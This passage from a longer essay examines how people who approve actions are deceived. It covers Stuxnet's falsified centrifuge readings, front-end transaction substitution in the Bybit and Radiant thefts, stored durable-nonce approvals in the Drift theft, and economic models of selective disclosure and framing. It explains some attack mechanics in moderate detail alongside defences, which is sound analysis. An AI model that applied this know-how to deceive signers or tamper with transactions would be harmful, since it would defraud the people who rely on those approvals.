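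Another possible explanation is that section A26 contained a badly made batch of centrifuges, although Albright and colleagues could not see why these would have taken so long to fail. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said staff had stopped a virus before it did any harm.

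The New York Times also reports a loss of just under 1,000 centrifuges, but dates it to the summer of 2010, a few weeks after Stuxnet's discovery. The inspectors' figures fit the earlier date better, because the inspectors recorded the disconnected cascades in February 2010 and their November report showed about 1,000 more centrifuges receiving gas than before.

At the end of 2010, Langner expected that Stuxnet had damaged many more centrifuges than the 984 in the institute's estimate. By 2013 he was more cautious, stressing that nobody had published how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports "could have had a completely different cause". His caution seems right, because although Stuxnet is a good explanation for the losses in A26, the public evidence for it is circumstantial.

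There is even less evidence about the overpressure attack. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that it could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18%, if those in the feed stage survived, and possibly a third of the cascade if they did not. The attack closed valves in only six of a section's 18 cascades, so on these estimates a single run would have destroyed up to about 6% of the section, or 11% if the feed stage failed too. The institute also noted that up to 20% of the centrifuges had crashed in the plant's first phase of operation, which is close to the 18% estimate for one cascade but higher than the estimates for a whole section. It says that incompetent operation could also explain the crashes.

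### How the operators responded

American intercepts indicated that the Iranians were "mystified" when centrifuges began to fail in 2008, according to The New York Times. One planner of the early attacks told the newspaper that they had expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Zetter likewise says that the engineers knew the centrifuges had a problem but could not find the cause.

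Stuxnet also interfered with attempts to investigate. Symantec found that when an engineer inspected the control program from an infected computer, the malware supplied a clean copy of the parts it had altered. If the engineer loaded a fresh program onto the controller from that computer, the malware infected that as well.

The inspection reports show that Iran then cut the number of cascades enriching uranium in A26 during 2009, while it continued to install centrifuges elsewhere in the plant. In November 2010 it briefly halted all enrichment at the plant without giving a reason. According to a later assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in Iran Times, the breakages "rattled the Iranians", who probably did not know the cause, and Iran shut down many cascades for months, which probably limited the damage. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response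 team told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010. None of these accounts comes from the operators who were watching the screens.

There is no documented case of an official at Natanz formally approving an action because of false readings. This limits the comparison with Captain Rogers, who had to turn a key before his ship could fire. The operators kept running a plant that they had reason to think was normal, and nobody asked them to approve the attack. But if the plant had required a supervisor to sign each hour that a cascade was safe to run, the falsified pressure readings could have led her to sign in good faith throughout the overpressure attack.

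### What a log of the screens would have kept

Suppose Natanz had also saved everything on its control-room screens in a tamper-evident log. During the overpressure attack, the log would have recorded the normal pressures the operators saw instead of the true ones. An auditor could later have proved that nobody had changed the entries, but would have been wrong to conclude that the pressure had been normal. By contrast, the Vincennes tapes preserved the true altitude but not what the captain heard.

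Recording the values from the controller's memory instead of the screen would not have helped, because the malware had already replaced them there. If Langner is right about the calibration, the separate pressure controllers were also working with false readings. Only the raw electrical signals from the sensors would have reflected the real pressure.

The log would still have helped an investigator. It would have shown that the operators had no warning on their screens, which matters when deciding whom to blame. It might even have exposed the overpressure attack. Over two hours, a 21-second loop repeats more than 340 times, and real pressures are unlikely to repeat so exactly. An analyst who looked for the repetition could have found it if the log stored readings often enough. The speed attack would have been harder to find this way, because a healthy cascade also produces constant speeds.

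### Signs that the malware did not hide

The malware could not disguise the sound of the centrifuges. Langner points out that staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 or more rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. Hagerott, a former chief nuclear engineer in the US Navy, describes high-pitched whines as the rotors changed speed and an even more noticeable silence when they almost stopped. If the rotors slowed by less than 200 hertz, as Albright and colleagues thought possible, they would not have gone silent, but their pitch should still have dropped.

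The amount of gas the plant used was another clue. Natanz normally needed about ten units of uranium feed for each unit of enriched product, but the Institute for Science and International Security found that it used more than this during most of 2007 and again from late 2008 into 2009. The extra gas may have gone into the dump tanks, where several tonnes of enriched uranium ended up. The institute thought the early version of Stuxnet might have caused some of this, along with the plant's other operating problems.

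Engineers could also have found traces in the computers. In Langner's laboratory, an infected monitoring computer queried the controllers every five seconds for data that was not part of the legitimate program. He thought anyone who examined this traffic properly would have realised within hours that something was wrong. Hagerott makes a similar point about routine analysis of computer logs, which could have revealed the malware even while the screens looked normal because logs record what the machines were doing. A pressure gauge wired to a separate display could also have exposed the false readings.

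The most obvious sign of the attack was broken centrifuges, but Iran was used to those. The protection system's screen marked each running centrifuge with a green dot and each isolated one with a grey dot. An official photograph from Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit shows him looking at the screens, where two dots are grey. Langner thinks the grey dots would have seemed normal to the staff, who had been dealing with rotor trouble since the plant opened.

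## What goes wrong when the screen and the signed action differ?

When an approver has to sign an action, an attacker can leave the facts alone and change the action between the screen and the signing key, unlike Stuxnet, which gave the operators at Natanz false information about their plant and didn't need anyone there to sign anything. In February 2025, three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own accounts. Their signatures were valid, but what they signed gave about $1.46 billion to hackers whom the FBI linked to the North Korean government.

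The principle of "what you see is what you sign" is meant to prevent such a substitution by requiring a computer to apply the signer's key only to content the signer has seen.

### How the display and the data come apart

Software has to turn the bits that the key signs into something readable, and the display and the bits can diverge in several ways.

Besides the rogue program Schneier described, altered hardware could send the smart card holding the key different data from what the signer saw, as Scheibelhofer notes in *What You See Is What You Sign* (2001). Alsaid and Mitchell point out in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* that malicious code could also alter a document after the signer has viewed it and before the program signs it.

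A signed document can display different text at different times even though its file hasn't changed. This can happen when the document contains a macro, a small program that runs when someone opens the file. An order could read "line 4" on the day the official signs it and "line 7" a week later. The signature would still verify, because the macro was already in the file when the official signed it. Alsaid and Mitchell cite demonstrations of this problem in Word, Excel, PDF and web documents.

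Some formats are ambiguous even without a macro. If a computer lacks the right font and substitutes another, the same file can take on a different meaning. Scheibelhofer also gives the example of white text on a white background, which someone might sign without seeing.

### Fixed formats, trusted displays and an objection

The simplest remedy is to sign only fixed formats such as plain text, which cannot contain macros. This suits a short order but not a spreadsheet that needs its formulas. Another method is to convert the document to an image, show the signer the image and sign that. Alsaid and Mitchell thought this worked well but reduced flexibility. They proposed having the program that created a document produce a version without active content. But an attacker could defeat that by disguising a Word file as plain text, so they recommended that the signature also cover the file's name.

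Scheibelhofer preferred to separate a document's content from its presentation. The document would hold only data, and a second file, called a stylesheet, would specify how to display it. A trusted authority would sign the stylesheet. If a ministry issued one for sales contracts, for example, the person who wrote a contract could not influence how it looked to the other party. The system would also reject a document that the device could not display in full, and it might warn a signer who did not know the language.

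All of this relies on a computer that has not been compromised. A trusted display is a screen that an attacker cannot alter even after taking over the main computer, such as the one on the small signing device Schneier had in mind.

Lioy and colleagues object that the principle is "intrinsically wrong", because nobody ever sees the bits. Showing the signer the raw bits would not answer them. As Scheibelhofer notes, even a row of ones and zeros relies on a convention about which symbol stands for which state, and most people could not read it anyway. Lioy and colleagues write their own requirement, equal meaning for signer and verifier, as

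F<sub>S</sub>(doc) ≡ F<sub>V</sub>(doc)

Here F<sub>S</sub> turns the document's bits into what the signer sees, F<sub>V</sub> does the same for the verifier, and ≡ means the two results have the same meaning.

This repair is sensible because a signer needs a faithful translation of the bits more than a view of them. But the formula compares only what two people see, and in a payment system or a power grid, a machine also acts on the bits. If an order opened the switches on line 7 and cut power to a city, but the signer's and the verifier's software both displayed "line 4", the formula would still be satisfied.

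### What Bybit's signers saw and what they approved

Bybit held much of its ether, a cryptocurrency, in a "cold" wallet, meaning one kept offline for safety. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, and it acted only on three authorised signatures. The signers reviewed each transaction on a web page run by a company called Safe, then signed with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key and has its own screen.

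On 21 February 2025, Bybit was moving ether from its cold wallet to one it used for daily business. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises his account that he was on Safe's genuine site and that the page showed the correct address and transaction. Half an hour later, the finance chief phoned him and said, "All of the ethereum is gone," according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report.

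Hackers had changed the code of Safe's page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from that code that when a Bybit signer pressed the button, the page set the original transaction aside and sent a different one to the hardware wallet. After the signer approved it there, the page restored the original, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

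| Part of the transaction | Routine transfer | What the executives signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's own everyday wallet | A program that the hackers had written |
| Amount of ether | The sum to be moved | Zero |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegate call", which runs another program with the wallet's own powers |
| Further instructions | None | A function named "transfer" |

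Despite its name, the function transferred nothing. The wallet stored a pointer to a separate program containing its rules, including the rule about three signatures. The hackers' function redirected that pointer to a program of their own. By signing, the executives let the hackers replace the rules for approving payments. The hackers then emptied the wallet of about 401,000 ether and some related tokens without any further signature from Bybit.

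Checking the signatures against the transaction could have exposed the switch, because they matched the altered transaction and not the original that the page had put back. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server stored the original with the mismatched signatures. Safe has since added a check, and the researchers confirmed that the server now rejects such a mismatch. That check might have raised an alarm at the first signature. But the hackers controlled the page, so they could have tried to submit the altered transaction itself and changed how the page displayed it.

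### Why three signatures and a separate device did not help

A rule requiring three signatures protects a company against one stolen key or one dishonest executive. But at Bybit, the security company Sygnia found the same altered file on every computer used to sign the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

The hardware wallets should have been more reliable, because the hackers had not altered them and they received the transaction that the executives were really signing. But Zhou said he did not check the data on his Ledger device before approving the transaction. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis said much the same of all the signers.

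What they would have seen there is less certain. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed it on a different device, the Trezor Model T. Devices that support a format called EIP-712 list the parts of the transaction, such as its destination and operation type. On other devices, the signer sees only a hash or a long string of characters. Approving data without being able to interpret it is called blind signing.

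Even the fuller display would have been hard to read. The most important change was a single digit, from 0 to 1, and Bybit had made a legitimate delegate call the month before. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that most users could not have noticed the difference, whereas CertiK says the signer "neglected" to verify the details. CertiK's criticism is fair if the device listed the destination, because the signer could have compared it with the address of Bybit's own wallet without knowing what a delegate call was. If the device showed only a hash, he would have needed a second computer to calculate the correct one.

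The industry had a warning in October 2024, when hackers stole about $50 million from the lending platform Radiant Capital. They showed its staff legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to their hardware wallets. CertiK says neither reviews of the screen nor simulations, which are trial runs of a transaction, revealed the problem. A simulation cannot expose a substitution if it tests the transaction on the screen instead of the one that reaches the device.

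### A second device that decodes the action

In the thorough check that Trail of Bits describes, the signer reads the transaction on her main computer and compares its hash with the one on her hardware wallet. She then uses another computer to confirm that this hash belongs to the action she intends, so an attacker would have to control both computers to fool her. The check takes several minutes, which Trail of Bits considers unrealistic for ordinary users. Three executives moving more than a billion dollars could easily have spent a few minutes each on it.

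A newer standard, EIP-7730, would let the hardware wallet translate actions into words. An application's developers supply a file that specifies how to describe each type of action. The device might then display "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC", an exchange of ether for a digital dollar, instead of a list of long numbers.

This is close to Scheibelhofer's signed stylesheet, and it also depends on whoever writes and checks the file. Ledger's security team did the checking at the time. Tampering with a transaction would always alter its description, as Trail of Bits says, only if the description covered everything that matters. The hackers at Bybit had called their function "transfer". A device that decoded only the name would have shown a harmless transfer of zero tokens. A device that relied on a register of known programs would have found no entry for theirs, and that alone should have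 made a signer stop.

Rivas and colleagues suggest making the action simpler. Bybit needed its cold wallet to do little more than send funds, yet the wallet could run any program that its signers approved. Ordinary transfers would be easy to describe on a small screen, and a wallet limited to them could not have carried out the hackers' delegate call. They add that an internal service could have checked each transaction against fixed rules before execution. These measures seem more dependable than a better display because they don't rely on a tired executive reading carefully at night.

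### How investigators recovered the altered code

Two minutes after the theft, the hackers replaced the altered file on Safe's server with a clean one. Anyone who inspected the site later that day would have found nothing wrong.

But browsers keep local copies of the files they load, and Sygnia found the altered code in the copies on the signers' computers. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, also has a snapshot from 19 February that contains the malicious code and one taken after the theft that does not, according to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*. The security firm Verichains, quoted in The Daily Hodl (2025), dated the replacement to 15:29 UTC on 19 February, almost two days before the theft.

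The code ran only for transactions from Bybit's wallet or from one other address, which Sygnia thought probably belonged to the hackers. That would explain why Safe's other customers had not reported a problem. CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that Safe traced the breach to a developer's laptop. Safe had earlier said that the attack did not compromise its "frontend", the part of the software that users see. That is hard to reconcile with the files in the signers' browsers, unless Safe meant only its master copy of the code.

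The archived copy shows what Safe's site was serving, and the copies in the browser files show that the signers' computers had loaded it. Neither records what appeared on the screen, so the evidence for what the executives saw is the code's design and Zhou's own account, which agree. Bybit was fortunate that the archive and the browsers had kept these copies for unrelated reasons.

### Drift and the delayed use of an approval

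At Bybit, the hackers used the signatures almost at once. The attackers who stole about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, collected approvals and waited before using them.

Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could approve an administrative change that took effect immediately. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds if nobody submits it. A feature called a durable nonce removes that limit so that people can sign offline and submit later. The signer cannot withdraw such an approval unless whoever controls the nonce account updates the nonce.

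BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the preparations from the blockchain and from Drift's own timeline:

- On 23 March 2026, four durable nonce accounts appeared. Two were linked to council members and two belonged to the attackers.
- On 27 March, Drift changed the council's membership, which cancelled the approvals that the attackers had collected.
- By 30 March, there was a new account linked to a member of the new council.
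- On 1 April, Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal. About a minute later the attackers submitted two stored transactions, which made them the administrators.

They then had Drift accept their own nearly worthless token as valuable collateral and borrowed real assets against it. They made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

The blockchain shows that two members' keys approved the transfer of control and when the attackers used those approvals, but it cannot show what the members believed they were signing. BlockSec attributed the approvals to "phishing or misleading signing requests", but it wrote this two days after the theft, before Drift had published a full analysis. Its suggestion that the change of membership made the members more willing to accept an administrative request is also a guess, though a reasonable one.

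Later that month, the law firm Crowell & Moring gave more background in *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), drawing partly on Drift's statements. From autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm met Drift's staff at conferences, joined working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own. The attackers also got malicious code onto devices through a legitimate app store. Drift blamed a North Korean group. The law firm says two members signed "unwittingly", but it does not describe the requests they received or what their screens showed.

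The theft is therefore difficult to classify. If the screens showed some other action, it was a substitution, as at Bybit. If they showed the real transaction in a form the members could not understand, it was closer to a misreading. The members might also have recognised an administrative change and believed a false explanation for it, although the word "unwittingly" makes that less likely. BlockSec says the members' keys were not compromised, which would rule out simple key theft, but that statement also predates a full analysis.

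The delay was a separate weakness, whatever the members saw. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the official at the grid company signs an order to disconnect line 4, and the order has no expiry date. Someone submits it three weeks later, when line 5 is out for repairs. Her screen was accurate, she understood the order, and the signature is valid, but she had agreed to a shutdown that afternoon, when line 5 could take the load. To prevent this, the order she sees and signs has to include the period in which it may be used.

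BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that the signer can revoke, along with a mandatory delay before an important change takes effect. Crowell & Moring suggest a delay of 24 to 72 hours. An expiry date stops an attacker from keeping approvals for later use, and a delay gives other people time to notice a pending change and cancel it. Drift had neither. A change in its membership accidentally cancelled the first set of approvals, but the attackers replaced them within days, so expiry alone would probably have slowed them down without stopping them.

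### Binance and attacks that bypass the approver

A better display would have helped much less in the largest of these thefts, in which hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the hackers used a fake job interview and a tampered software tool to reach engineers' computers. The breach began in June and spread in September and October to the systems of Binance's wallet developers. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, adds that the hackers exploited one of the company's internal AI tools.

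These accounts, which rely on Binance's own investigation, describe compromised devices and signing systems and do not attribute the theft to an approver who misunderstood a transaction. At Bybit, three people looked at a screen and made a decision, so a trustworthy screen could have changed the outcome. If attackers can make the signing system act without such a decision, a clear description of the action on the approver's device does not help. An investigator with only the valid signatures could not tell the two situations apart.

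### What a perfect display would leave unsolved

If every approver had used a tamper-proof device that showed a full description of each action in plain words, and approvals had expired within a minute, Bybit's executives would have read that they were about to replace the rules of their wallet. They would presumably have refused.

The executives might have approved such a change if they had been expecting it. The attackers could have sent them a convincing message, apparently from Safe, saying that hackers had found a flaw in the wallet and that only an immediate upgrade would protect the funds. The device would then have described the action correctly, but the executives would have approved it for a false reason.

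The grid official is in the same position when someone has altered the temperature reading. If the company added the reading to her screen and to the signed data, her signature would also cover the 104 °C reading, but the line's actual temperature would still be 65 °C.

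## How can true but selected information win an approval?

Suppose instead that the 104 °C reading is genuine, but the grid official gets it from a contractor who earns money from repairs and doesn't mention that the line has since cooled. Economists have studied this kind of selection for decades, usually with judges, voters or company directors as the approvers. Some of their models show how much a supplier of information can gain without lying. Others show when a sceptical approver can get the supplier to disclose everything.

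### Formal and real authority

The official has the right to decide, but in practice the contractor may decide for her. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, and their aims are not too far apart, overruling him risks replacing an acceptable proposal with a worse one, so she does best to approve what he proposes.

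In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only he succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α is at most 1, and it is higher the more closely their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected benefit is

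EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose she finds the answer in 20% of cases and he finds it in 90%. She gains 100 from her favourite project and 60 from his. She makes the choice in 20% of cases, and he effectively makes it in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. Her expected benefit is 63.2 (0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 60). She approves every project that goes ahead, but he effectively chose more than three-quarters of them.

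Overload and urgency shift real authority further towards the subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's account of urgency, the sooner a project will become obsolete, the sooner the superior stops investigating and approves it. A subordinate whose favourite project doesn't suit the superior might therefore gain by submitting it late, although a superior who understood this would examine late proposals more closely.

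Adding approvers does not always help. When several people share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to spend time checking, and the total amount of checking can fall. More approvers do help when checking gets much harder the more of it one person does, because several people who each check a little then achieve more than one person could. None of Bybit's three signers seems to have checked the transaction on a hardware wallet, which is consistent with shared responsibility reducing checking, though nobody has shown that they were relying on one another.

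The subordinate also has a reason to withhold facts that would make the superior's checking easier, because a better-informed superior is more likely to choose her own favourite project instead of his. In the model, he shares such facts only if the benefit he would get from her favourite, as a fraction of the benefit from his own, exceeds his chance of finding a project himself. A subordinate who finds a project 90% of the time would therefore share them only if her choice would give him more than 90% of the benefit his own would.

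Aghion and Tirole assume that even a self-serving proposal is at least as good for the superior as doing nothing. That assumption is often false for a grid official or a ship's captain. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals could do real harm, the superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate presents evidence that rules out the harmful ones. She must be able to verify that evidence, and the subordinate may still have chosen which evidence to collect.

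### A truthful test that doubles the approvals

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much a supplier can gain from that choice. In their example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction must report the full result of his investigation to the judge, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The same numbers apply to the grid official.

Suppose the official knows that 30 of every 100 requests to shut down a line are justified. She considers a needless shutdown exactly as bad as a missed one, so she approves a request if the chance that it is justified is at least 50%. With no further information, she would refuse them all. The contractor wants as many approvals as possible. He cannot alter or hide the result of an inspection, but he can choose which inspection to carry out.

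A perfect inspection would identify the 30 justified requests, and she would approve only those. He wins more approvals with an inspection that gives some false alarms. For example, he could measure only the hottest stretch of each line at the hottest time of day. A line in real trouble will always be over the limit there, but so will many safe lines.

His best inspection raises an alarm for all 30 justified requests and for three-sevenths of the 70 unjustified ones, which is another 30. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a shutdown is justified after an alarm:

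(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This just meets her threshold, so she approves all 60 requests that raised an alarm, and half of those approvals are mistaken. She refuses the other 40 requests because they raised no alarm, so she can be certain that they are unjustified.

The contractor cannot win more than 60 approvals, because at least half of the requests she approves must be justified and only 30 requests are. By the same reasoning, if a share p of requests is justified and her threshold t is higher than p, his best inspection wins approval for a share p/t of all requests. A threshold of 90% would cut his approvals from 60 to about 33, of which about three would be mistaken.

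### Why an official who knows the design still consents

The official in this example knows that only 30% of requests are justified and that the contractor designed the inspection to get as many approvals as he could. But when an alarm arrives, it has exactly a 50% chance of being right, so refusing would be no better than approving.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles such a tie in the supplier's favour, but the result barely depends on this assumption. If the inspection gave 29 false alarms instead of 30, an alarm would be right slightly more than half the time, and approving would be better than refusing.

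Her loss becomes visible only over many decisions:

| What the official learns about 100 requests | Justified requests approved | Unjustified requests approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The result of the contractor's best inspection | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| The result of a perfect inspection | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The contractor's inspection gives her real information and she uses it correctly, but she makes no more correct decisions than she would by refusing every request without reading it.

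She would do better if she could commit in advance to approving only when an alarm is at least 90% likely to be right. The contractor would then have to offer an inspection with no more than three false alarms, and she would decide about 97 requests correctly. This works only if he believes she would keep the commitment. If he used a weaker inspection and it produced an alarm that was 60% likely to be right, she would prefer to approve the request, given how she weighs the consequences. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge cannot make such a commitment, but an organisation could make one for its officials by writing the higher threshold into its rules.

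The contractor's best strategy changes if most requests are justified. If 60% are, the official would approve every request without further information, so he does best to give her none. She approves all 100 requests, and 40 of those approvals are mistaken. A file with very little information can therefore result from selection, just as a persuasive one can.

Her mistakes are also all approvals. With the contractor's best inspection, she never refuses a justified shutdown, but half of the shutdowns she approves are unjustified. An auditor who checked only her refusals would find no mistakes.

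Kamenica and Gentzkow assume in their calculation that the supplier reports whatever his inspection finds, and they argue that this is realistic in several settings. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Many suppliers face no such rule, but Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a supplier who is free to hide or distort his results gains no more than one who must report them, because a rational approver takes into account that he might be hiding or distorting them.

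He can therefore get at most sixty approvals from an official who understands his position. He could get more from one who doesn't, because if she believed that every alarm was correct, she would approve every request for which he could produce an alarm.

### Choosing the options

A supplier who controls which options reach the approver can gain still more, even when she knows all the relevant facts. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes on public spending, such as those on school budgets. Only one body may make a proposal, and voters can accept or reject it but not amend it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. A body that wants the largest possible budget will propose the highest figure that a majority still prefers to this fallback. The worse the fallback is for voters, the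 higher that figure can be.

Suppose the grid official thinks line 4 needs a four-hour shutdown for repairs, and considers an hour too many as bad as an hour too few. The contractor charges by the hour and wants the longest shutdown he can get. If a three-hour shutdown will go ahead even if she refuses his request, refusing leaves her one hour short, so she will accept up to five hours. If refusing means no repair at all, it leaves her four hours short, so she will accept up to eight. In that case, he can get twice the shutdown she wants by never offering her a four-hour one.

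Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. If replacement is worthwhile, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. But voters will accept a more expensive replacement for a crumbling bridge than for a sound one, so the department can build a larger bridge where the existing one is worse.

Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a test. School districts in Oregon could raise a certain amount of tax without a vote, and the limit depended on a 1916 figure that had grown by 6% a year. Districts that happened to have a low figure in 1916 had a worse fallback sixty years later. If the theory is right, these districts should have spent more than similar districts with a high figure. They were still developing the statistical test when they published, so their article supports the theory with logic and examples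 but not data.

One of their results is that a large majority of voters can be better off when the proposer may spend a moderate sum without asking them, which is a problem for anyone who wants more decisions to need approval. If voters must approve every dollar, refusal leaves them with nothing, and the proposer can use that threat. The researchers thought plans to make US government agencies justify each programme's whole budget from zero might strengthen the agencies for this reason. An official whose refusal would halt all work on a line is in a similarly weak position, even though she has more formal authority than one who could veto only the expensive parts.

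In these examples the proposer wants something that the approver doesn't. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that the choice of proposal can go wrong even when their interests conflict much less. In its model, an adviser agrees with the decision-maker about which projects are better, but gives no weight to what she could gain by rejecting them all. To avoid rejection, he leans towards projects that look good to her, even when both of them would be better off with a different one. An engineer might know that replacing an obscure component would do more for line 4 than cutting back trees, but recommend the trees because the official is more likely to agree. She would then approve a sensible project without hearing about the better one.

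### Framing the same facts

Even when an approver has all the options and all the facts, the way a supplier words them can change her decision. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told students that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes.

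One group of 152 people read about lives saved. Programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain result, programme A. A second group of 155 read about deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while programme D gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain result, programme C.

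Programmes A and C are the same, because 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, and programmes B and D are also the same. The change of wording alone moved 50% of respondents from one option to the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explain this by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved feels a little less valuable than the one before, so saving 200 people feels like more than a third of the benefit of saving 600, which makes the certain option attractive. Each further death also feels a little less bad than the one before, so the certain loss of 400 people feels worse than two-thirds of the loss of 600, and people prefer to gamble.

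Later researchers have mostly found the effect again, but smaller. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that when 36 teams repeated the experiment in 2014, the effect was 53% to 67% of its original size. The psychologist David Mandel had suggested that the effect came from loose wording, because readers could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this by repeating the experiment with precise wording, and they report in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that the effect remained.

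Gaines's own attempt is the main exception. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to choose between ways of loosening their state's pandemic rules, with 600 deaths a week at stake. The wording changed the share choosing the certain option by only about 5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. He thought people living through a real pandemic might have considered the question more carefully. But the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of the disease. That is the opposite of what his explanation predicts, although the group was too small for a firm conclusion. His question also repeated the total of 600 when describing the lives saved, which made it easier to see that the options were equivalent.

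Gaines compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020, most of which showed a clear effect. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a page in FORRT's replication database, lists four successful replications of work from the 1981 article. That count is weak evidence, because at least one of the four tested how people value information they already own. The pandemic estimates and the 36 teams' work are better evidence, and they suggest that wording often matters in choices like these, but less than the original 50-point difference implied.

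Giving the approver both slanted descriptions may not have the same effect as giving a neutral one. Gaines tested this with a third group, who read about the lives saved and the deaths together. They chose the certain option more often than either of the other groups. This is only one experiment, so the evidence is limited.

A supplier can also change a decision by splitting it up. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices about money after looking at both:

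- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

73% of people took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined results to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

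The people in the larger group had seen both choices before they answered, so they could have added them together. An official who receives a request about line 4 on Monday and one about line 5 on Thursday is less likely to notice how they combine. She might approve each on its merits, and so approve a combination she would have refused in a single request.

### When silence counts as bad news

An approver may be able to counter some selective disclosure by treating whatever the supplier leaves out as evidence against him. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed this argument in 1981. In their models, a seller can withhold information but cannot lie, because the buyer can verify anything he shows her. He ends up revealing everything, because a sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything he withholds.

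Suppose a certified inspection scores every shutdown request from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest case, and each score is equally common. The contractor can show the official the certificate or leave it out, and the higher she thinks the score is, the longer the shutdown she allows. If she assumed that requests without a certificate had an average score of 3, contractors with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The missing certificates would then be 1s, 2s and 3s, which average 2. Once she realised this, contractors with a 3 would do better to show theirs. That would leave the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so contractors with a 2 would show theirs as well. In the end, only contractors with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing the certificate, so the official can infer that a missing certificate means a score of 1.

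This is a strong result because the official only has to know what the contractor wants, know that he has a certificate, and draw the right conclusion when he doesn't show it. It requires no law compelling disclosure and no investigation by the official. The same reasoning would have defeated the contractor who mentioned the peak temperature of line 4 but not the current one, since the official knows he can read the current temperature and should ask why he left it out.

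But scepticism about silence does not solve the problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. They also analysed a version of their model in which the supplier may conceal the result of his inspection but the official knows which inspection he carried out, and the outcomes were the same. Because the official is sceptical of silence, the supplier has to reveal everything he found. But he deliberately chose an inspection that would not tell him more, one with 30 false alarms, so she still approves 60 requests and is wrong about half of them.

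### When silence has an innocent explanation

The argument of Grossman and Milgrom also fails if the approver cannot tell whether the supplier has any evidence to show. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye made this point in 1985 about company managers who may or may not have received news about their firm. Investors cannot punish silence as if it always hid bad news, because some silent managers have no news.

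Suppose that only half of the contractors have had an inspection, and the official cannot tell which. Of every 100 requests, 50 have no certificate to show, and their true scores average 3. The other 50 have a certificate, ten with each score. If the contractors with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, she receives 70 requests without a certificate. The average score of those 70 is

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 = 2.57

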